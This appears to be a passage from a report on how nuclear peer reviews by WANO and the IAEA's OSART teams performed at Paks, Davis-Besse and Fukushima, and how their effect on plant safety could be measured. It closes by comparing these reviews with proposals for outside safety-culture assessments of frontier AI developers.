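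At 21:53, instruments detected radioactive krypton escaping from the fuel, and the shift supervisor ordered everyone out of the area. The staff suspected a leak in one assembly. When they lifted the lid on 16 April, a camera showed that all 30 assemblies were damaged, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Too hot to handle*. The IAEA's experts thought much of the damage came from thermal shock, the sudden cooling of overheated fuel. They found no sign that radiation doses to workers or the public had exceeded annual limits.

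The earlier batches had seemed to go well, which made the staff more confident. But two of the three earlier batches of hot fuel had also waited about 100 minutes with the weak pump running, and the experts thought the water might have boiled then too. The plant had been lucky that the crane was free sooner on those occasions.

### What a reviewer could have seen at Paks

WANO's first review, in 1992, was far too early to be relevant to the tank. Even a recent review would probably have missed the cleaning of hot fuel, which the contractor began only five days before the accident. A team visiting in 2001 might have watched the cleaning of cold fuel and been reassured.

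A review team at Paks in April 2003 could still have overlooked the tank. The plant had handed the tank's operation to Framatome ANP, and its own operators only selected the fuel and moved it in and out. An OSART team's review areas largely follow the plant's own departments. A reviewer who spent the week with the control room crew would have seen them following proper procedures, while the contractor worked in the same building with procedures that the plant's operators had never approved.

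The experts who came in June 2003 found much that a peer reviewer would normally notice. Most of the valves and controls at the contractor's station had poor labels or none, and somebody had taped over some of the indicators. Refuelling staff had agreed verbally to check the fuel's position by a method that differed from the written procedure and proved unreliable. On 15 March, an auditor from the plant was watching when both pumps lost power at once. The safety analysis required separate supplies, but both pumps ran from the same circuit breaker, and the auditor did not see why this mattered.

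Some of the weaknesses at Paks existed before the tank was installed. Departments mostly communicated through their managers, and housekeeping was poor even in parts of the building where the contractor had not worked. Reviewers could have found these problems in earlier years. But the plant had run well for some time, and the IAEA team observed that this makes a weak safety culture hard to recognise. The Hungarian regulator had written letters that suggested a decline at Paks, but it did not collect them into a file until after the accident. Good results misled the regulators in both countries, and they could mislead a peer reviewer too, since he arrives knowing how much electricity the plant produces and how seldom it breaks down.

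Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA's mission had concluded that the operator, the vendor and the regulator shared responsibility. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, was not satisfied. Hungarian campaigners had asked for an international inquiry without limits on time, money or scope, but the government had invited the IAEA for ten days instead. WISE also complained that the regulator had said too little about its own mistakes. The Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority devoted about a page of its summary for the commission above it to evaluating its own safety directorate.

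The experts found a great deal in those ten days, which weakens the complaint about the length of the visit. They knew which tank to look at, and the regulator had sent them its investigation in advance. An ordinary review team has more time but has to choose what to look at among thousands of jobs, most of which are going well.

### How much to blame the reviewers

Peer review teams visit only every few years, for two or three weeks, so they cannot fairly be expected to catch everything. That is a good defence at Paks, where the dangerous work had hardly begun. It is less convincing at Davis-Besse, even though NRC inspectors stationed there all year also missed the corrosion. Crews cleaned the coolers 28 times between 1998 and 2001, and a team visiting in almost any month of that period could have found the evidence in the logs.

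The regulator's failure is also a poor excuse for peer reviewers, who are supposed to see what inspectors do not. If reviewers and inspectors both trust a plant because of its record and accept the same explanations from its engineers, the review adds little to the inspection. Reviewers could make this less likely by asking on the first day for a list of the repairs and cleaning jobs that staff have repeated most often. The NRC's task force recommended something similar for NRC inspectors, including a closer look at the radiation doses that workers receive from repeated tasks. Reviewers could also ask which contractors are on site and who supervises them. They could make both requests without already suspecting that boric acid is corroding the vessel or that fuel is overheating in a tank.

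Judging peer review by these two cases alone would be unfair. If a reviewer in 1999 persuaded another plant to trace its leak, no hole formed, so there was no inquiry or leaked report to record the success. The signs at Davis-Besse also look more obvious in a table than they did to people who met them one at a time, among hundreds of other small defects. But unrecorded failures can also make peer review look better than it is. The cavity was found only because a nozzle tipped over, and other hazards that reviewers missed may have been quietly repaired or may still be there.

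A fairer test would start from defects rather than accidents. INPO or WANO could take a random sample of serious defects that had existed for several years before plants found them, including those that never hurt anyone. It could then check whether its reviewers had visited during those years and what they had written. Both organisations already have the necessary reports and could publish, without naming plants, the share of defects that reviewers had noticed.

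## Fukushima and the hazards that reviews left out

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The emergency power supply took over, and the safety systems worked as designed. Then a tsunami about 13 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for 6.1 metres. The water disabled the emergency power supply, most of the instruments and the seawater cooling. The operators lost almost all control over the three reactors that had been running, and the fuel in all three melted.

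At Davis-Besse, a curious reviewer could have asked why crews kept cleaning the same coolers. The central mistake at Fukushima was setting too low a height for the tsunami that the plant had to withstand. That height was part of the plant's design basis, the set of accidents and natural hazards it should survive. WANO and the IAEA's OSART teams judged how people ran a plant and took its design basis as given.

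### What TEPCO had calculated

The designers based the plant's design tsunami height on the highest water level recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. Relying on historical records was normal at the time. TEPCO later raised its estimate several times, as the table shows. The heights in the table come from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* and are in metres above the local reference sea level.

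| Year | Tsunami height | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | The Chilean tsunami | Used it to design the plant |
| 1994 | 3.5 | The same tsunami, reassessed | Nothing, because it considered measures unnecessary |
| 2002 | 5.7 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised pumps by 20 centimetres, among other changes |
| 2009 | 6.1 | The same method with newer data on the seabed and tides | Raised pump motors |
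| 2011 | 13.1 | The actual tsunami | |

The civil engineers' method assumed that no earthquake would cause a tsunami from the stretch of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima, because none was on record there. But in 2002 Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had proposed that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO made a trial calculation based on this proposal, using the wave from an 1896 earthquake farther north. It gave a height of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the plant's water intake and 15.7 metres once the water had run up the land. Another trial calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres.

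TEPCO followed up on these results. It dug about 50 boreholes along the coast to look for deposits from the old tsunami, and found them at two of five locations. It reported its findings to the regulators and, with other utilities, asked the civil engineers' society to check the earthquake models. The society was still checking them in March 2011. In his 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA's director general wrote that TEPCO had taken no interim measures and that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had not required it to act promptly.

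TEPCO had an argument for waiting, since the society's method was the accepted standard and TEPCO's own engineers doubted the trial results. The IAEA's experts agreed that checking such results could reasonably take months or years, but argued that a company with credible evidence of a serious danger should take temporary precautions while it checks.

TEPCO's tsunami specialists had no training in nuclear systems and did not understand that a flood could cut off all the plant's power and melt the fuel, so they did not realise how urgent the threat was. They also did not tell the departments responsible for the plant's safety and design that the water might rise far above the level of the site.

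Two other plants on the same coast had better protection. At Onagawa, 120 kilometres away, Tohoku Electric had raised its design height from about 3 metres in 1970 to 13.6 metres in 2002, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres. The owner of Tokai Daini built a wall 7 metres high around a pump room after the local prefecture updated its earthquake model, and the wall held back a wave of 5.4 metres. Both plants shut down safely. More careful management was only part of the explanation, because Onagawa has a V-shaped coastline that amplifies tsunamis and a longer record of large earthquakes nearby. But both cases show that Japanese operators were able to act on new estimates before a disaster.

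### Which reviewers had visited TEPCO

In February 2010, WANO told its members that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received one of its peer reviews, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Fukushima Daiichi must therefore have had at least one before the accident, but the findings are confidential.

In November 2004, an OSART team with experts from eight countries visited another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast. It had seven reactors and was then the largest nuclear plant in the world. The IAEA's report on the mission is public. According to its foreword, OSART reviewers begin by assuming that the plant complies with its own country's safety rules, and a mission is no substitute for the exhaustive safety assessment that regulators normally require from the plant or its owner.

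Several earthquakes struck during the team's visit. The reviewers watched how the staff responded and called the response very professional. Their task did not cover the plant's design, including whether it could survive a much stronger earthquake. In July 2007, an earthquake exceeded the plant's design basis. The reactors shut down safely, but a fire broke out on the site.

Reviewers have good reasons to leave such questions to others. People who run nuclear plants are rarely seismologists, and a visit of less than three weeks is too short for them to work out how large an earthquake a site might face. But this arrangement protects the public only if somebody else assesses the hazards. Japanese rules did not require operators to reassess their tsunami hazards, and NISA had no legal power to impose new requirements on existing plants in response to accidents and near misses elsewhere. The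 reviewers may well have been right to assume that TEPCO's plants met the national requirements, but those requirements offered little protection against a large tsunami.

### Weaknesses the reviewers could have raised

Some other weaknesses that contributed to the disaster, including emergency planning, were within the reviewers' scope. The OSART team praised a "very good comprehensive emergency exercise" at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. After Fukushima, the IAEA's experts found that TEPCO's accident plans had assumed that if one reactor had trouble, its neighbours would keep running normally. The company had no plan for several reactors losing all power at once with no neighbour able to supply them. When this happened, the operators quickly prepared hoses and pumps but failed to lower the pressure inside the reactors, because they had been given no way to do so without electricity.

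A reviewer at a plant with seven reactors could have asked what the crews would do if all seven lost power, without needing an opinion about tsunamis. The 2004 exercise may still have deserved the praise, since a team can judge how well people carry out a drill without asking whether the drill is hard enough. NISA had been reluctant to allow complex drills because it feared the public would conclude that nuclear plants were unsafe.

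In 2004, the OSART team also reviewed how the plant learned from events elsewhere. A relevant event had occurred in December 1999, when a storm flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France. The French operator then reassessed the flood risk at all 19 of its sites, raised sea walls, and installed watertight doors. TEPCO examined the event but made no changes. The team at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had French expertise, but none of the six proposals it singled out as most significant concerned flooding or experience at foreign plants.

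Less than six weeks after the team left, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at India's Madras plant. The plant's operator installed a diesel generator two metres above ground level, moved other power equipment higher, and built a protective wall. TEPCO decided the flooding needed no further study because it had done little damage and had the lowest rating on the international scale for nuclear events. The IAEA's experts thought measures like the French ones might have affected the outcome at Fukushima, but did not claim that those measures would have prevented the accident.

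TEPCO had its own warning in 1991, when a broken pipe in a turbine hall let seawater into a room housing emergency power equipment. The leak should have shown that a flood could disable the generators, but TEPCO took no action. Peer reviewers are well placed to find events like this in a plant's records, because they can ask what would have happened if more water had come in, even if they don't know where it might come from.

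### How TEPCO dealt with bad news

TEPCO's falsification of safety records came to light in 2002. According to the OSART report, this disclosure "scandal" forced all seven units at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to shut down for extensive inspections. By the time the OSART team arrived, TEPCO had reorganised the plant and set up an audit department of about forty people that reported to the company's chief executive. The inspections had also exhausted the staff, whose average overtime rose from 233 hours per person in 1999 to 472 in 2003.

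The reviewers recommended better monitoring of safety performance and a more integrated approach to managing safety, and they urged managers to watch for signs of overwork among staff. They also noticed that people were unclear about who was responsible for what in nuclear safety, quality assurance and engineering. This finding came fairly close to the problem with the tsunami calculations, which never properly reached the people who could have understood the danger.

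But TEPCO's reforms after 2002 mainly addressed honest record-keeping and compliance with the rules, and Fukushima Daiichi could remain exposed even if staff kept honest records and followed the rules. According to TEPCO's analysis, which the IAEA cites, people at the company feared that publicly admitting a weakness beyond the design basis would make the plant look unsafe and lead to a long shutdown or expensive alterations. The costly shutdowns after the scandal may have strengthened this fear. A reviewer who checked whether technicians reported faulty equipment would probably have missed this fear.

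One of the OSART team's 2004 proposals, that the plant prepare better for fires, did concern something that mattered in 2011. After the earthquake and fire of 2007, TEPCO improved the firefighting systems at all its plants, made it possible to pump water into the reactors with portable pumps, and built emergency centres that could withstand earthquakes. The IAEA's experts judged that these changes helped significantly in the response at Fukushima. The OSART team may have contributed to the changes, but the earthquake was probably the main reason for them. The experts noted that operators and regulators in several countries seemed to learn more from events at home than from events abroad.

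All these weaknesses stemmed from a shared belief that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", as the IAEA's director general put it. NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report* recounts that operators accepted this belief and that neither regulators nor the government challenged it. The IAEA's experts recommended OSART missions as one way of finding such unchallenged assumptions. The 2004 mission suggests that inviting foreign reviewers is not enough if nobody asks them to question the assumption.

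### WANO's twelve projects

WANO set up a commission within weeks of the accident to decide how it should change. The commission delivered its final report in September 2011, and the members unanimously accepted its recommendations at a meeting in Shenzhen the following month. WANO turned them into twelve projects, which WANO (2015) describes as follows:

| Project | What it required |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Peer reviewers examine how the plant and its parent company would respond to an emergency, starting in April 2013 |
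| Emergency support plan | WANO informs its members and coordinates their expert help for the stricken plant within 72 hours |
| Severe accident management | Plants have the people, equipment and instructions they need to limit the damage from a severe accident |
| Early event notification | WANO sends chief executives a short factual report on any newsworthy event |
| Onsite fuel storage | Reviewers check how quickly the plant could respond if used fuel lost its cooling |
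| Design safety fundamentals | Reviewers use information about the design to judge how the plant manages its important safety features |
| Peer review frequency | Reviews every four years instead of six |
| Peer review equivalency | WANO sets criteria for accepting other organisations' reviews in place of its own |
| Corporate peer reviews | WANO also reviews company headquarters |
| WANO assessment | Each reviewed plant receives a confidential score |
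| Visibility and transparency | WANO explains its role to the public and shares more information among its members |
| Internal assessments | WANO reviews its own regional centres and London office every four years |

In 2018, WANO's chief executive reported that all twelve projects were complete and that members had carried out about 6,000 safety improvements (Prozesky, 2018, in *Enhancing Nuclear Safety and Reliability*). That number is hard to interpret, because a new sea wall and a pump raised by 20 centimetres might each count as one improvement.

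The first five projects mostly prepare plants to respond once an accident has begun. Prozesky described this as a deliberate shift from WANO's earlier focus on prevention. The shift makes sense after Fukushima, because a crew that has practised cooling a reactor without mains power is better prepared whether the cause is a tsunami, a fire or something nobody has thought of. These projects also let reviewers reduce the danger from errors in a plant's design basis without having to find them.

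More frequent reviews of Fukushima Daiichi would have helped less, because reviewers who did not examine the design would still have had no reason to question the 6.1 metres. The corporate reviews are more promising because they take reviewers to the headquarters, where they might meet specialists whom plant staff rarely see.

### What WANO still leaves out

WANO's commission identified the lack of attention to the design basis as a gap. Since then, teams have received general information about a plant's design before each review. They can check, for example, whether the staff understand which equipment is essential and keep it in working order. According to WANO's 2019 summary, its standards now also call for "well-managed and understood" margins of safety in the design.

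However, WANO does not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it, as it emphasised in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). When Nuclear Engineering International asked Prozesky whether the new reviews would have picked up the problems at Fukushima, he said only that WANO would now have "a better chance".

If an invited review team had visited Fukushima Daiichi in 2010, it could have learned that the plant was prepared for a tsunami of 6.1 metres and that important electrical equipment stood low in the buildings without watertight protection. It could have asked how the crews would cope with a higher flood, and criticised them for having no answer. But it could not have recommended moving the equipment or building a higher wall. It would have heard about the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate only if it had spoken to the engineers who knew about it, or to someone they had told.

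WANO has reasons not to recommend design changes. A member may be less willing to invite reviewers who could demand a new sea wall, and engineers from a different type of plant can mistake an unfamiliar design for a dangerous one. Such recommendations might also make it less clear that the operator is responsible for its own plant.

Reviewers could still go a little further without judging the design. They could ask every host whether anyone, inside or outside the company, has calculated a hazard greater than the plant can withstand, and what precautions the company is taking while it checks the result. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2010, a truthful answer would have been that TEPCO had such a calculation and had taken no precautions. The reviewers could have recorded this as a weakness in management without deciding whether the calculation was correct. The question would not uncover a hazard that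 nobody had calculated.

### What changed in the OSART reviews

The 2004 mission reviewed emergency planning but had no separate area for accident management, which is what operators do to protect the reactor once an accident goes beyond the design basis. When the IAEA returned to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2015, its review included severe accident management (IAEA). This is now a core area of OSART missions.

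The 2015 team also raised two problems that the 2004 team had left out of its main proposals. According to TEPCO's summary, the 2015 team recommended that the company make better use of important lessons from abroad and that the station write its own emergency plan. In 2017, a follow-up team judged progress on the foreign lessons satisfactory. Both reactors under review had been idle for several years by then, as the IAEA noted, so the reviewers had little chance to see whether the changes would last in normal operation.

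### Who does review the design

Checking a plant's design is mainly the job of its national regulator. After Fukushima, regulators in many countries introduced new requirements that led to improvements at plants, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). By 2014, governments were reporting that they had reassessed the natural hazards at individual sites and added ways of coping with a long loss of power and cooling. In 2011 and 2012, nuclear plants in the European Union went through "stress tests", which examined how they would withstand extreme events and did not depend on an invitation from the plant.

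The IAEA also reviews natural hazards, but only on request and through a separate engineering service. NISA asked for one of these reviews after the 2007 earthquake. In early 2008, 12 experts spent five days in Japan examining earthquake safety, plant condition and fire protection at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa (World Nuclear News, *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings*, 2008). They confirmed that the earthquake had done no significant damage to the parts that mattered for safety. The IAEA (2008) warned that its findings did not replace the full safety assessment that a national regulator needs for licensing.

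Foreign specialists in natural hazards were therefore working with TEPCO and NISA around the time TEPCO calculated that a flood at Fukushima Daiichi could exceed 15 metres. But NISA had invited them to study a different plant, which an earthquake had already hit.

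## Whether reviews changed how plants are run

Plants act on most of the OSART reviewers' findings, at least by the time the reviewers return to check. The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 percent of the findings. Greg Rzentkowski, the agency's director of nuclear installation safety, said the commitment seen on these visits showed "just how effective" the missions are.

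The analysis shows that hosts take the advice seriously. It is weaker evidence that the missions make plants safer, because a plant might have fixed the same problems without a review, or its staff might return to their old habits after the reviewers leave.

### Resolved, or only in progress

The 95 percent combines two quite different verdicts, since a plant can be making "satisfactory progress" on a finding with much of the work still to do.

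The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018*, a working document, gives the verdicts separately for 14 follow-up visits, which were presumably among the 35. The plants had resolved 52 percent of 228 findings, were making satisfactory progress on 46 percent, and had made insufficient progress on 2 percent. They had resolved 55 percent of the suggestions but only 47 percent of the recommendations, which were the changes reviewers most wanted. The IAEA says, reasonably, that recommendations are generally more significant and can take longer.

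The two ways of counting can give very different impressions of a single plant. In January 2026, an OSART team returned to Heysham 2, a British plant that EDF Energy runs. According to the IAEA's *OSART follow up mission report*, the original mission had asked the plant to improve the condition of some of its equipment and its control of fire doors and storage, among other things. Progress was insufficient on only one finding, so the plant scores about 95 percent on the IAEA's usual measure. But it had resolved only 32 percent of the findings in 27 months.

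The table compares Heysham 2 with Torness and with another plant, where the IAEA followed up a 2009 mission. The percentages for Heysham 2 imply that it had 19 findings.

| Follow-up | Findings | Resolved | Satisfactory progress | Insufficient progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 visits, 2016–2018 | 228 | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Plant reviewed in 2009 | 21 | 29% | 62% | 10% |
| Torness, 2019 | 19 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
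| Heysham 2, 2026 | 19 | 32% | 63% | 5% |

The share of findings resolved also depends on when the reviewers return. The Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates had resolved every finding from a 2017 mission by the time of the follow-up, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*. But the follow-up took place after the plant had begun operating in 2020, so its managers had at least three years, and they had to finish much of the work anyway before they could start the reactor. Public accounts don't always give the resolved share. When a team returned to Kozloduy in 2014, NS Energy reported only that every finding had received one of the two favourable verdicts.

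The IAEA has longer-running figures for a sister programme, SALTO, which reviews plants that want to operate beyond their original lifetime. According to *SALTO Missions Highlights 2018–2022*, plants had resolved 48 percent of the findings at follow-ups between 2007 and 2015, but 32 percent in each of the two later periods. The share with insufficient progress rose from 5 to 14 percent and then fell to 10 percent. The IAEA attributes many of the recent failures to the pandemic, company reorganisations and political decisions about whether to keep plants open. The pandemic cannot explain the whole trend, because the resolved share had already fallen by 2015–2018. However, that middle period covers only 50 findings, so a few difficult cases could have changed its percentages by several points.

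### Who judges the progress

The people who judge a plant's progress helped write the findings, so they have an interest in concluding that their advice worked. They interview staff, read documents and inspect the plant rather than simply accept the managers' account, but neither they nor the managers benefit from a bad verdict.

The reviewers sometimes give bad verdicts, as they did at Heysham 2, and they can be cautious about good ones. At the Leningrad plant in Russia, a follow-up team praised several improvements but said more time was needed to show whether others, including efforts to control radioactive contamination, were fully effective and would last, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes improved safety at Leningrad plant*.

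The IAEA is less careful when it interprets its own totals. It attributed the lower number of OSART findings in 2016–2018 to plants applying its safety standards more fully. When SALTO teams recorded more findings per mission in most areas, it attributed the increase to better-trained reviewers, a wider scope and clearer standards. Either explanation may be correct. But if the IAEA treats a fall in findings as a sign of better plants and a rise as a sign of better reviewing, no number of findings could be evidence that the programme isn't working. The IAEA also concluded that the latest SALTO follow-ups demonstrated the programme's effectiveness, although the share of findings resolved was a third lower than in the first period.

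Some of the weaknesses would probably have been fixed without a mission. If a plant declares a weakness before the mission and then carries out its own plan to fix it, the follow-up still counts it as a resolved finding. The mission deserves some credit if the plant only looked for the weakness because reviewers were coming, but not if the plant's own auditors had already found it.

The IAEA could test this by asking each host how many weaknesses its internal audits found in the year before the mission, and how many of those it fixed within 18 months. If plants fix about half of these too, foreign reviewers may be good at finding problems but add little pressure to fix them.

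### Which plants are in the figures

OSART results come only from plants whose governments asked for a mission. By 2022, France had hosted 34 missions, Germany six and Argentina one, according to an IAEA brochure. A plant in a country that routinely invites reviewers is probably used to criticism and has staff who know how to respond to it. Its results are weak evidence of what a plant would do if its government invited a review only under pressure.

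Hosts might also avoid a follow-up visit if they have made little progress. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had carried out 227 missions but only 167 follow-ups, according to its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Most of the gap of 60 probably comes from older missions, since follow-ups became standard only in 1989. Between the end of 2018 and the end of 2024, the IAEA carried out 26 follow-ups and 23 new missions, so few recent hosts seem to have avoided a second visit.

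The IAEA does not routinely return to a plant for a third visit. This matters most for habits, which are easier to keep up for 18 months than for ten years. At Torness, the national regulator appears to have found weaknesses in the control of procedures again within about two years of the IAEA declaring that problem solved. Where regulators' inspection reports are public, they could provide the same kind of check on other plants.

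The IAEA could also use its own records to check whether fixes lasted. By the end of 2018, it had carried out 204 missions at 116 plants, so many plants must have hosted more than one. For those plants, it could count how many findings from the first mission reappeared in the second. If a follow-up team had marked a finding as resolved and a later team made it again, that would be strong evidence that the fix was temporary. The IAEA planned a 2025 meeting on the effectiveness of OSART, where this would have been a good question to raise.

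### The same weaknesses at plant after plant

Even if every host permanently fixed its own problems, the programme could do more good by helping other plants learn from them, which is the stated purpose of the IAEA's mission summaries. The table lists some of the most common weaknesses found in 15 missions to plants in 12 countries between 2016 and 2018.

| Weakness | Missions that found it, out of 15 |
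|---|---|
| The plant does not always identify and reduce ordinary workplace hazards | 8 |
| Managers do not consistently set, explain and enforce what they expect of staff | 7 |
| The plant does not do enough to keep reducing radiation doses | 6 |
| Maintenance tools, stores and workplaces are poorly controlled | 6 |
| Staff do not consistently use techniques for preventing mistakes | 5 |
| Working practices do not prevent contamination from spreading | 5 |
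| Corrective actions are late or inadequate, so an event may happen again | 5 |
| Staff do not identify and report equipment defects | 4 |
| Investigations of events are too slow or too shallow | 4 |

Later teams made some of the same criticisms at Shin-Kori 2 in South Korea and San'ao in China. In its 2025 safety review, the IAEA wrote that missions "continue to identify" weaknesses in management expectations, operations, maintenance and learning from experience, among other areas.

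Most of these findings came from different plants, so their recurrence does not mean that the advice failed where it was given. Some of the recurrence also comes from the method, because OSART teams examine the same areas everywhere and a heading as broad as "management expectations" will fit something at almost any plant. No plant can fix housekeeping permanently, since old equipment keeps developing faults and new staff keep arriving with bad habits.

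But these weaknesses should be among the easiest for a future host to avoid. Its managers know more than a year ahead that reviewers are coming, and they can read what earlier teams found. A plant that still fails to notice defective equipment has probably not learned much from the others. At Heysham 2, for example, the reviewers' concerns included the condition of equipment, several years after reviewers had criticised field operators at Torness, run by the same company, for overlooking minor defects.

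One reason may be that plants are weak at learning in general. In 2016–2018, OSART teams most often cited the requirement on feedback from operating experience, which covers how a plant learns from its own and others' mishaps. Twelve of the 19 findings in that area were recommendations rather than suggestions, and the teams found only one good practice in it across all 15 missions. The IAEA attributes the frequent citations partly to the fact that nearly every activity at a plant depends on correcting past errors. That makes the weakness more important, because a plant that does not learn properly from its own leak is unlikely to learn from a leak at a plant on another continent.

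International reporting is also sparse. The IAEA's database of operating events is meant to let every country learn from the others, but governments submitted only 65 reports to it in 2024, when the world had 415 operating power reactors. Operators learn of more events than this through WANO's own confidential exchange.

Training is a more hopeful case. Among the areas that teams reviewed at every plant, it had the fewest findings per mission, as it had in the previous three years. The teams also recorded nine good practices in training. The IAEA thinks plants improved their training by copying good practices from earlier missions. If this is right, plants learn from one another when the lesson is concrete, such as a better simulator exercise. A manager's habit of noticing when people cut corners may be harder to copy. National regulators have also given training decades of attention, so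 the IAEA's explanation is only one of several.

### Shutdowns, safety systems and radiation doses

Whether fewer things go wrong would be a better measure than the number of completed recommendations. WANO has published performance indicators since 1991, and INPO uses the same kind of data to set goals for American plants. The best-known indicator is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which the protection system stops the reactor because a measurement has gone out of range.

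Automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell dramatically over about 20 years, according to the NRC. In the 2007 fiscal year, there were about 50 at roughly 104 reactors, and emergency safety systems activated only about 25 times. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a page on a website for nuclear workers, has more recent figures, but they also include shutdowns that operators start by hand. That broader count peaked at 69 in 2013 and has averaged 41 over the last five full years. Because this average is below the 2007 figure even with manual shutdowns included, automatic shutdowns have probably continued to fall, although the country also has about ten fewer reactors.

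The international figures also improved, but then began to level off. An undated World Construction Network article on WANO's indicators describes several years of consistent improvement in unplanned shutdowns, workers' collective radiation dose and the volume of waste before the plateau. The article raises the question of whether the industry had reached the limit of what it could improve. Reviews might still be preventing a decline as equipment ages and experienced staff retire, so a plateau would not show that they had stopped working. But it would be equally consistent with reviews that had never made any difference.

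In 2005, the median American plant had no unplanned automatic shutdowns, for the eighth time in nine years, according to The Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Energy Industry Maintains Near-Record Levels of Safety and Operating Performance*, so this measure had no room left to improve. The exception was 2003, when a blackout across the Midwest and the East Coast shut down nine plants. The figure got worse that year because of the grid failure rather than poor operation of the plants. A median also doesn't show how the worst plants perform, and those plants matter most to an industry that fears a single accident. WANO's international figure for shutdowns is a mean, so bad plants do affect it, but most of WANO's other indicators, including radiation dose, are medians.

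The figures for safety equipment were just as reassuring. For 11 straight years up to 2005, at least 94 percent of key safety systems at American plants met the industry's goals for being available when needed. Those years include the entire period in which boric acid was corroding the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse. Nobody had thought to measure the thickness of the steel, so the indicator did not reflect the damage.

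Good indicator results therefore show that a fleet has fewer of the problems people already count. This is valuable because each unplanned shutdown strains equipment and gives the crew a chance to make a mistake. But the results provide little information about rare hazards, and they don't show why the numbers improved.

### Separating reviews from everything else

INPO began reviewing American plants when much else about them was changing. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at the plants. Utilities replaced unreliable equipment and rebuilt their control rooms, and crews gained years of experience. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner, and some weak plants closed and dropped out of the averages. INPO reviewed every plant, so there were no unreviewed American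 plants to compare them with.

Research on the method of peer review does not answer the question either. Wahlström and colleagues described a review as an intervention that affects both the hosts and the reviewers, but did not measure the effect. They did mention a review that clearly had one. After a review of all its nuclear plants in the 1990s, the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro shut several of them for extended periods. But that review was neither a WANO review nor an OSART mission, and a company willing to have its whole fleet examined may already have been ready for drastic action.

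WANO introduced its reviews gradually, which would allow a better comparison. By early 2000, about half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted one, and WANO expected to reach the rest by 2005. A researcher could check whether shutdowns and radiation doses fell faster at the early plants than at those that had not yet hosted a review. If they did, and the gap then closed as the later plants hosted theirs, this would be fairly good evidence that the reviews helped. The main difficulty is that the early hosts were volunteers, and their managers may have been making other improvements at the same time. The researcher would have to check whether the early plants were already improving faster before their first review.

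WANO's present schedule largely removes this problem, because every member hosts a review every four years whether or not it wants one. In any quarter, some plants have just had a review and others are still years away from their next. Changes that affect the whole industry, such as new rules in a large country or a rise in the price of electricity, should affect both groups. A study could therefore follow each plant through its review cycle and compare it with similar plants under the same regulator at different points in theirs.

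Measurements should begin about two years before a visit and continue until the plant starts preparing for its next review. Plants prepare for a year or more, so much of the improvement may come before the reviewers arrive, and a baseline taken six months beforehand would include that improvement. If the review changed how people worked, the improvement would last, but if the plant mainly tidied up for its visitors, its maintenance backlog would shrink before the visit and grow again afterwards.

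The review dates would have to be independent of the plant's condition. Managers have some say over timing, so the researcher should use the date implied by the four-year cycle rather than the date the team actually came. Pandemic travel restrictions stopped nearly all SALTO missions in 2020 and most of 2021, so some plants had to wait for a review for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. Comparing them with plants reviewed just before the restrictions would show whether a long delay did any harm.

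Shutdowns are too rare for such a study to detect a modest effect by counting them alone. At the recent American rate, 400 reactors would have about 175 shutdowns in the year before their reviews, and about the same number in the year after if the reviews made no difference. Chance could easily make these totals differ by about 35. Even a study covering every reactor over a full four-year cycle could therefore miss an improvement of less than about a fifth.

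WANO's quarterly indicators, which World Nuclear News describes, would help because most of them change more often. Some would need careful interpretation, because if a review persuades staff to report more defects, the number of recorded defects will rise even as the plant gets safer. The researcher should therefore give more weight to results that don't depend on staff reporting habits, such as the radiation dose workers receive during a standard job.

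WANO already has the review dates and the indicators, and it could let a researcher use them under a confidentiality agreement without publishing any plant's results. It could also test directly whether changes last. Each year, it could choose a few recently reviewed plants at random and send two or three reviewers back after six months, with only a few days' notice. They could skip the full review and spend a night shift watching whether supervisors still walk the site and whether the crew reports the first oil leak it passes.

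## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

Nuclear plants have invited foreign reviewers in for more than forty years. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Outside reviews of these companies have mostly consisted of testing their products. Testers may learn that a model gives dangerous advice, but not whether managers listened to an engineer who wanted to delay its release.

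The tests have limits even as evidence about models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from the results beyond the test's specific settings. This is one reason to examine the company as well as the model. Few reviewers did so until recently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 outside assessments concentrated on models and only rarely covered safety culture.

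### Proposals to assess safety culture

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that companies developing high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their work is safe enough before going ahead. The regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global threat. Most of the evidence would be technical, but a company might also have to do well in an independent assessment of its safety culture. They described the IAEA's OSART missions as a model for this assessment.

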